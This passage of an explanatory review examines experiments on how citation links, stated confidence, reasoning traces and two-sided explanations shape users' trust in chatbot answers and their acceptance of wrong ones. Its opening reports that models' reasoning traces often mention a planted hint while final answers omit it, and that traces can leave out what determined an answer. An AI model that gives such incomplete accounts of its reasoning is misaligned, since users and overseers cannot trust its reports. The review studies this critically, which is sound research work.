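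In a rough keyword count, about 88% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Users of commercial chatbots often see only a summary of the trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of developer documentation, reports that some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. A summary can leave out a hint that the trace mentions but is unlikely to add one, so summaries probably reveal hints no more often than the traces did in Young's results.

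An unfaithful explanation can still help a user catch errors. In the maze experiments, the highlighted paths helped because people could see whether a path crossed a wall, even if the AI hadn't chosen its exit by following that path. Faithfulness matters more when users can't check the reasons themselves and treat the explanation as a record of how carefully the model worked.

### Stated confidence

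A tool's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The table compares three ways it could show its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.160 |
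| 96% on 75 answers, 32% on the other 25 | 72 of 75, 8 of 25 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 99% on every answer | 80 of 100 | 0.19 | 0.196 |

Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

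The first two displays are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model that always states its average accuracy. A company could therefore advertise a well-calibrated display that doesn't help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

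Models differ widely in how well their stated confidence tracks their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for things a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five models scored worse than this guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Most of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial questions and on questions about the exact wording of books.

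ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and discrimination, as the first two rows of the table show. Better evidence that a display could help users comes from the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Its stated confidence covered the whole range and clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. The questions were unusual, though, and the models had to give a number, which chatbots seldom do unless someone asks.

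Other studies found that stated confidence was much less accurate for particular models and tasks. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a task on which average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Overconfidence varied by task, and the worst failures came where the model's internal probabilities indicated uncertainty.

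A model's internal activity may indicate its reliability better than the confidence it expresses. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their expressed confidence. Adjusting the confidence signal to match the accuracy signal reduced calibration error. A chatbot's developer could in principle build a confidence display this way, but a user who asks "how sure are you?" gets only the stated figure.

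Verbal hedges were a poor guide to accuracy in the Tow Center's test. Columbia Journalism Review reports that ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 responses. Even if all 15 were wrong answers, 89% of its errors came without a hedge. The assistants in the BBC and EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, so refusals also gave users little warning.

Audits can't show whether users notice these faults. A user who clicks a dead link may become suspicious, which could protect them, but a user who never clicks may find it as reassuring as a working link. Users can spot an unsupported claim only by reading the source, and they can't tell when a trace omits the real reason for an answer.

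## Experiments with sources and citations

Researchers test how citation links affect users by showing people the same answers with and without them. Some experiments record whether people accept wrong answers, while others only ask how much people trust what they read. The first kind gives more favourable results for citations, mainly because its links were good.

### Links and accepted errors

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question had two possible answers, and participants got help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so most participants had reason to look at Theta's responses.

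The researchers independently varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether an explanation followed it, and whether three clickable links appeared below it. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. Theta was therefore wrong half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this or give them feedback on their answers. They also asked participants not to search the web on their own.

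The researchers asked ChatGPT to write explanations justifying both right and wrong answers, and they took the links from Perplexity. All the links led to real, relevant pages, which were mostly accurate as far as the researchers could check. Someone who opened a link under a wrong answer therefore had a good chance of finding evidence against it.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
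|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values are calculated from the two agreement rates. The first two are negative because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the true answers to the chosen questions tended to sound less plausible than the false ones.

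Links alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right answers by 6. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant, so links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, which means they mostly made people more willing to accept answers in general.

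Many chatbots show an explanation and links together. In this experiment, people who saw both agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers, compared with 78.2% for people who saw neither, so adding the explanation cancelled nearly all of the reduction in accepted errors that links achieved alone. People who saw both could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people who saw only links (d′ of 0.10 versus 0.15), but they were more willing to accept any answer.

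Whether the explanation is worth adding therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong. If half the answers are wrong, these agreement rates imply 474 bad decisions per 1,000 answers with links alone and 485 with links and an explanation. If 5% are wrong, they imply about 287 with links alone and 229 with the explanation added, because most answers are right and users reject fewer of them when they see the explanation. Kim and colleagues also note that when the model is much more accurate than its users, links alone can lead to lower overall accuracy than links with an explanation. The man on warfarin might still prefer links alone, because even at a 5% error rate, adding the explanation raises the number of accepted errors from 34 to 38 per 1,000 answers, and one of those errors could give him a serious bleed.

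Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own population figures, around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, and there were only three, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the questions. But it fits the account in which a feature helps if it makes errors easy to spot, since readers could find the Brazil error by comparing the two population figures, without checking another source.

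On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well Theta justified its wrong answers at 2.81 when it gave only the answer, 3.90 with links and 5.51 with an explanation. Explanations were rated higher than links, although people accepted more errors with an explanation than with anything else. Links also raised the rating of wrong answers, but made people less likely to accept them.

### Who opens the links

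Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. Another 45 clicked at least one link on all four questions that had links, and the rest did so on one, two or three. Overall, participants opened at least one link in 26% of the cases where links were available.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People who clicked also spent about a minute longer on the question.

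These comparisons don't show how much clicking helped, because participants chose whether to click. The gap could exaggerate the benefit if people opened links when an answer sounded wrong, since they might have rejected it anyway. It could also understate the benefit if the people who clicked were those who had no idea, and who might have done worse than average without the link. The comparison between answers with and without links is more reliable, because links were assigned at random. When the answer was wrong, participants were right 19.5% of the time without links and about 27% of the time with them.

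Even the people who clicked a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Opening a page doesn't guarantee finding the relevant fact. One link for the Brazil question led to the CIA World Factbook's entry on Brazil, where a reader would have to find the population and compare it with that of the whole continent.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had links but didn't open them agreed with 75.8% of wrong answers, compared with 80.5% when there were no links. This gives no sign that unopened links make people accept more errors by looking reassuring, but the comparison suffers from the same self-selection, so it can't rule out that effect. In their written comments, participants did describe links as a sign of credibility. One said that links made the answers feel "more credible", and another called their absence "a red flag". Twenty-nine people said they had gone against Theta's answer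 when it had no sources, and 45 said they had done so when the sources contradicted it.

People check sources more when the setting encourages it. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT supplied sources in 47 cases, usually because participants asked for them, and participants checked them in 30 (64%). One person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then opened the sources and found that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. Participants reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. In four of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer. People thinking aloud in front of a researcher are probably more careful than they would be alone.

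Making links more prominent may not persuade many more people to open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four citation layouts on 394 people: a list that users had to expand, cards that appeared when they hovered over a citation, a list at the foot of the answer, and a sidebar aligned with the text. The more visible layouts produced much more hovering, but clicking was infrequent in all four. The layout hardly changed how people rated the system. Only the sidebar increased how much participants changed their agreement with the views they were reading about, so a layout can make an answer more persuasive without getting many people to check it. The more visible layouts also reduced learning at first, and the benefits appeared only as people used more of the sources.

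### Links and trust

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. It measured trust but not whether people accepted errors. Each participant read answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews and were worded the same for everyone. Only the presentation varied, so any difference in trust had to come from the features around the text or from what the researchers told participants about it.

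Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend. The table compares five groups with one that saw a plain AI answer.

| What the group saw | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
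|---|---|---|
| Clickable links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting of uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| A note on how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| The same text, presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is probably real, but less certain than the main analysis's p-value of below 0.001 suggests. When the researchers reassigned people to groups at random 500 times to see how often chance would produce an effect this large, the p-value was 0.03. Even a small effect could influence many people if AI search is widely used. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries and found that the use of AI search was expanding rapidly worldwide.

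The best-known result of the MIT experiment is that links raised trust even when they were bad. For seven of the nine queries, the researchers made a second version of the answer in which they replaced one link with a broken one (five cases) or one to an irrelevant page (two cases). Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad link, which was not a significant difference, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 0.05. Even participants who saw a bad link in their first answer, when they were spending the most time on each page, didn't trust that answer measurably less.

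This doesn't show that people trust answers whose links are all fake, because the other links in each answer still worked. Someone could have opened one good link, been satisfied and stopped checking. The result for irrelevant links is also much less precise than the result for broken ones, because it is based on only two queries.

Two of Google's own answers contained errors that the researchers hadn't planted. In one, about government policy to fight inflation, Google had recommended more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, although the article's title should have made people suspicious, but had no significant effect on trust in the answers about healthcare or vaccines. With nine queries, some of these differences could be due to chance.

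The highlighting imitated Gemini's old double-check button, with green for supported statements and orange for doubtful ones, but the researchers applied the colours by hand after checking the claims online. The experiment therefore tested visible warnings about particular sentences. Highlighting lowered trust even when green appeared alongside orange, and trust was a further 0.34 points lower when only orange appeared. People with highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer, while people with links spent about six seconds more. The researchers didn't test whether trust fell most where the answer was actually wrong, so the highlighting could simply have made people more cautious about every answer.

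The note on how AI search works described its purpose, strengths and weaknesses, and warned that it might misrepresent facts. On average it had no effect on trust. But despite its warning, people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it, and people with less education became more willing to share them. The table combines positive and negative feedback from other users, whose effects roughly cancelled out, but trust was 0.21 points lower when participants were told that most users had found such answers unhelpful. The small gain in trust from presenting the text as an ordinary search result was not statistically significant under the stricter test.

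Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested both valid citations and entirely wrong ones. About 300 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from one to ten. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Of those shown citations, some got valid ones, which were the top Google results for the answer's text, and the rest got links chosen at random from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared only as a number in brackets, and users had to hover over it to see the web address.

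People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and a random citation looks exactly like a valid one until someone hovers over it. But 42% of people with citations hovered at least once, and those given random citations got them throughout, which probably explains their lower trust. Someone who asked about the Moon and found a link about party etiquette had good reason to doubt the next nine answers too.

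People who hovered over citations also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues read this as support for a theory of trust as "anti-monitoring", which holds that people check up on those they don't trust. But people may instead have lost trust because of what they found. Average trust was 7.55 when people had hovered over random citations and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference well within chance. Random citations apparently stop raising trust once someone looks at them. The comparison of zero, one and five citations also treated every rating as independent, although each person gave ten, so it overstates how certain the result is. Because the participants asked whatever they liked, the researchers had no record of which answers were correct.

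Two other experiments suggest that the effect of sources on trust varies with what people see and what they are asking about. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer, but participants couldn't open them. Trust wasn't measurably higher with the icons than without any indicator, although the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one at MIT. Participants rated incorrect answers almost as accurate as correct ones (3.63 versus 3.78 out of five), even though one incorrect answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected trust.

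In Łajewska and Balog's *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants chose the response they found more trustworthy, and the researchers measured how explanations changed that view. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. Several of the MIT queries were about contested policies, which may be one reason links had such a small effect there.

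### More detailed evidence

With a conventional citation, the user has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a tool that breaks a chatbot's answer and the source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Users can see which of the answer's claims the papers support, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

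Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used the tool to edit a language model's draft of about 300 words on four papers about Mars missions. They did a similar task with a simpler interface, where clicking a sentence showed the source passage behind it. The experiment therefore compares detailed citations with ordinary ones, and can't show what would happen without citations.

Trust in the language model averaged 4.22 out of seven with the simpler interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant drop. But participants edited the text about as much with both interfaces. The researchers measured reliance by how similar the edited version was to the original draft, from zero to one, where one means no changes. It was 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

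The participants' comments suggest that many lacked the time to act on their doubts. The researchers had asked them to aim for 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question. More than half complained about the time limit. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated PaperTrail as harder to use, and one found it cluttered on a small laptop screen. PaperTrail was meant to make checking easier, but it may have made it harder for first-time users in a hurry.

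The experiment gives weaker evidence than it seems to that reliance didn't change, because with 26 people and widely varying scores, it could have missed a moderate change in either direction. The researchers had also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because they hadn't engaged with the tool and others because delays had prevented them. A more fundamental problem is that the similarity score measures how much people edited the draft, regardless of whether the edits were needed. A scientist who checked every claim and found nothing to change would get the same score as one who never read the draft, and a scientist who corrected one crucial number would score close to full reliance. Trust was, however, less closely related to reliance with PaperTrail. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.57 for the simpler interface, where people who trusted the model more also edited less.

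Other work suggests that evidence close to the answer can help people judge it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the steps and results of the analysis behind them. Compared with people who had no explanation, people who had these citations rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. Showing the code behind the analysis was less effective at lowering the ratings of incorrect claims. These results suggest that the citations helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones, though the evidence comes from ratings rather than decisions.

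The form of the supporting material also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people an AI's answers along with the source document. Some also got passages retrieved from the document, and others got an explanation written by a language model. Compared with the document alone, the passages led people to accept fewer answers, while the explanation led them to accept more and to trust the AI more. The higher acceptance went with poorer detection of errors. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, evidence and explanation had opposite effects. Participants didn't trust the explanation itself any more than the passages or the document, so it could sway them even if they didn't rate it highly. When an answer was a list or a summary, though, people with passages were slightly less accurate than those with only the document, perhaps because a few passages can't show what a summary has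 left out.

### Why the results differ

The main conflict is that links led people to accept fewer errors in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but raised trust in the experiments by the MIT researchers and by Ding and colleagues, even when some or all of the links were bad. These results are compatible if the effect of a link depends on whether people open it. Most people don't, and for them a link mainly makes the answer seem credible. The few who do can use it as evidence for or against the answer.

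The balance between the two effects depends on how many people check. Suppose, using Kim and colleagues' figures for wrong answers, that clicking a link lowers acceptance from 80.5% to 63%. If a quarter of users click, links reduce accepted errors overall unless they raise acceptance among everyone else by about 6 percentage points. If only one user in 20 clicks, a rise of about 1 point among the others would cancel the benefit. This calculation assumes that people who click are otherwise typical, which they may not be. Even so, it shows how the same links could reduce accepted errors in an experiment but have no effect, or increase them, in a product that people use in a hurry.

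The quality of the sources matters at least as much. Kim and colleagues showed users links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even under wrong answers, so opening one usually gave the user a chance to catch the error. They warn that junk sources presumably wouldn't help and could make an answer look more trustworthy than it is. Audits of commercial tools have found many links that don't support the sentences they are attached to. A user who opens such a link learns less, and may be reassured if the page is on the right subject but doesn't address the claim.

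The experiments also gave people different tasks. Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose between two answers to an obscure question, which a single fact on the linked page could settle. The MIT participants only had to rate answers, many of them about policies on which they probably already had opinions, so they had little reason to look for errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' participants had to edit a technical summary under a time limit, and checking it took far more effort.

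The studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. A rise in average trust, such as the one in the MIT study, could result from people trusting right answers more, wrong answers more, or both. Kim and colleagues found that when wrong answers had links, people rated them as better justified but agreed with them less often. If they had collected only the ratings, their results would have looked much like those from MIT. The MIT results also can't show that links led anyone to act on a false answer. Willingness to share is closer to behaviour than a trust rating, but it is still only a stated intention.

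None of these experiments recorded how often people accept a wrong answer when its links are genuine and on topic but don't settle the question. Kim and colleagues recorded how often people accepted errors, but they used good links. The MIT researchers and Ding and colleagues used bad links and measured only trust. The man on warfarin would face this problem if he opened a hospital leaflet that warned about bleeding in general but didn't mention ibuprofen.

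## Experiments with explanations and displayed reasoning

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, short explanations made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Chatbots also show reasoning traces and summaries of them, and a developer could have a model argue against its own answer. Researchers have compared these forms of explanation, and have planted flaws in displayed reasoning to see which people notice them.

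### Traces, summaries and one-sided explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge whether the AI model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were correct. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges and were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, but familiar enough for them to follow an explanation. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered incorrectly. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

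There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, written by another model
- a one-sided explanation, written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a user judged correct that were actually wrong. When half the answers are wrong, this equals w ÷ (c + w), where c and w are again the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. False trust can therefore fall when people accept more right answers, even if they accept as many wrong ones as before.

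| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (c) | Wrong answers accepted (w) | False trust | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

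The d′ values are calculated from c and w. As a check, w can also be derived from the paper's figures for accuracy and recall (another name for c). Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is (c + 1 − w) ÷ 2, so w = 1 + c − 2 × accuracy. This gives 53% for the answer alone, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary, 58% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with the two-sided one. These figures differ a little from the w values used for d′ because the paper gives slightly different values of c in two places. The differences affect only the comparison between the trace and the answer alone, where the trace either raised acceptance of wrong answers by about two percentage points or left it unchanged.

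Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that they increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But by their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They suggest that this group knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation, which would mean that the explanations helped.

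The first claim doesn't fit the trace either. A feature that merely persuades should raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but people who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more right answers and almost the same share of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation comes closer to merely persuading, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. Palod and colleagues also say that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the trace produced the same accuracy as that explanation and a slightly higher d′. The two-sided explanation stands out instead for having the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.

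Even that result is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 52 of 96 wrong answers accepted with the answer alone and 45 of 96 with the two-sided explanation, a difference of seven judgements. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points either way, and would probably be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgements. The trace's effect on right answers is a little more certain, at 15 points with a margin of about 13, but it is the largest of several comparisons and could be partly due to chance.

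Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations without any record of how R1 had worked, while the traces were text R1 had produced before answering. Audits have found that even traces can leave out what determined the answer.

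When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. The paper's figures imply that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. An unhelpful trace may therefore have been a weak sign that the answer was wrong, which would explain how traces helped people who couldn't solve the problems themselves. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

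Explanations can also raise people's confidence in their decisions without improving them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either a written rationale or a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's answer. They could revise their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of five) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

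### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation for the man on warfarin might include the points that people often take ibuprofen for back pain and that food can protect the stomach, along with the warning that combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. He could see that he should ask a pharmacist even if he knew nothing about warfarin. Palod and colleagues compare the format to peer review, in which an editor weighs a reviewer's points for and against a paper.

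The disadvantage of two-sided explanations is that they also include arguments against right answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people with two-sided explanations still accepted more right answers than people with no explanation, but fewer than people with the trace. If the same rates applied to a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, users given a two-sided explanation instead of the trace would accept about 3.5 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 answers, but reject about 69 more right ones. That is roughly 20 rejected right answers for each error prevented, which is worthwhile only where errors do serious harm.

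*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides a second test, with 192 people. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, discussed the question with an AI model and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both options before the discussion. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

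People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. However, their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than that of people who had not read the arguments. They ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone. They were also worse at judging their own chances of being right, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (lower is better).

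The arguments seem to have weakened the model's influence in general. Recchia and colleagues predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but found no evidence of this. The benefit when the model was wrong also came from an analysis they had not planned in advance. The two experiments suggest that two-sided explanations lead people to accept fewer errors. It is much less clear that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because greater caution could produce most of these results.

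### Flawed steps and confident tone

A reasoning trace might help a user catch a wrong answer if the user notices a mistake in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice such mistakes. They showed each of 800 crowd workers a picture and description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the reasoning intact in some cases, and in the others they removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

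Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
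| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were fairly good at noticing contradictions and invented details, but worse at noticing missing steps. Calculated with the false alarms in the first row, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and only 0.7 for missing steps. Missing steps are harder to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. If a chatbot's reasoning about warfarin and ibuprofen dealt only with the stomach lining and never mentioned bleeding, every sentence could be true and the conclusion still dangerous. Missing steps were also the most common error when the researchers examined the reasoning of six AI models. But some participants who didn't report a missing step may have thought it too obvious to need stating, rather than overlooked it.

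The researchers also varied the tone with words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

The effect of a confident tone on people's ability to tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning is less certain. The three rates average 46%, close to the average of all four rows in the table (48%) and well below the average for flawed reasoning (58%), so they seem to include cases with no planted error, where reporting an error is a false alarm. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so it probably also caused people to overlook some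 real flaws.

Participants who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as those who saw flawless reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who reported the error trusted it much less (1.99). This suggests that noticing a flaw lowers trust, but people who disliked the verdict or already distrusted AI may have looked harder for mistakes. Having just reported an error could also have made people give lower ratings. Because Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, their participants were probably more alert to them than ordinary users.

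The experiment measured judgements of reasoning and ratings of trust. It didn't measure whether people acted on a wrong answer, and moral questions seldom have a right answer that anyone can check. A chatbot can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, so a user who spots a flaw and rejects the answer may be rejecting a correct one.

The layout of the reasoning affects how easily people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems and identified the faulty step if there was one. With ordinary text, they succeeded 73.5% of the time. The rate was 80.6% with an interactive version that showed one colour-coded step at a time, 82.5% with one that set out the steps like lines of computer code, and 85.6% with a diagram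 of how each number led to the next. People using the diagram were also about seven seconds faster per problem than people reading ordinary text. However, the solutions came from a pool of 450 flawed and 50 correct ones, so the study provides little evidence about whether the new layouts also led people to reject more correct solutions.

Another visual aid made people worse at spotting wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) tested reasoning with highlights on the facts that the model had taken from the question. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw highlights took nearly 25% less time than people who saw plain reasoning, and they correctly judged more of the right answers (84.5% compared with 78.8%). But they correctly judged only 54.8% of the wrong answers, which was worse than people who saw plain reasoning. The highlights apparently made answers look better supported, whether they were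 right or wrong. The mathematics layouts may have worked better because they showed how each number followed from the last, and the planted mistakes were in those steps. A highlight can show that a number came from the question without revealing that the model misused it.

### Explanations beside the evidence

Some explanations describe evidence that the user can also read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of explanation with 208 people acting as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. They could also open two documents the AI had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

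One group got an explanation of the verdict, which summarised how the documents supported it. Another got an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents and the claim agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. A third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

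| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The d′ values, again calculated from the two rates, are almost identical. People who got an explanation of the verdict used slightly more verdicts of both kinds, and people who got an explanation of the uncertainty used slightly fewer, but these differences could easily be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reports a separate test for wrong verdicts that also found no significant difference between the groups. Trust ratings didn't differ measurably either, although people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restatement.

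The explanations did make participants less likely to open every document. Without one, 83% opened them all, compared with 57% of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those given an explanation of the uncertainty. Even the lower figures are far above the 26% of cases in which Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link. Here the documents opened in the same window, so they took less effort to reach. The task may also have encouraged reading. Pilot participants, who had to say whether the claims were true, concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make participants consider its verdict. They also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, which chatbot users can't assume.

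The experiment recorded a behaviour, but choosing "do more research" carried no penalty and didn't oblige participants to do any. They could also choose it without recognising that a verdict was wrong, so the rates at which they chose it for wrong verdicts probably overstate how well they caught errors.

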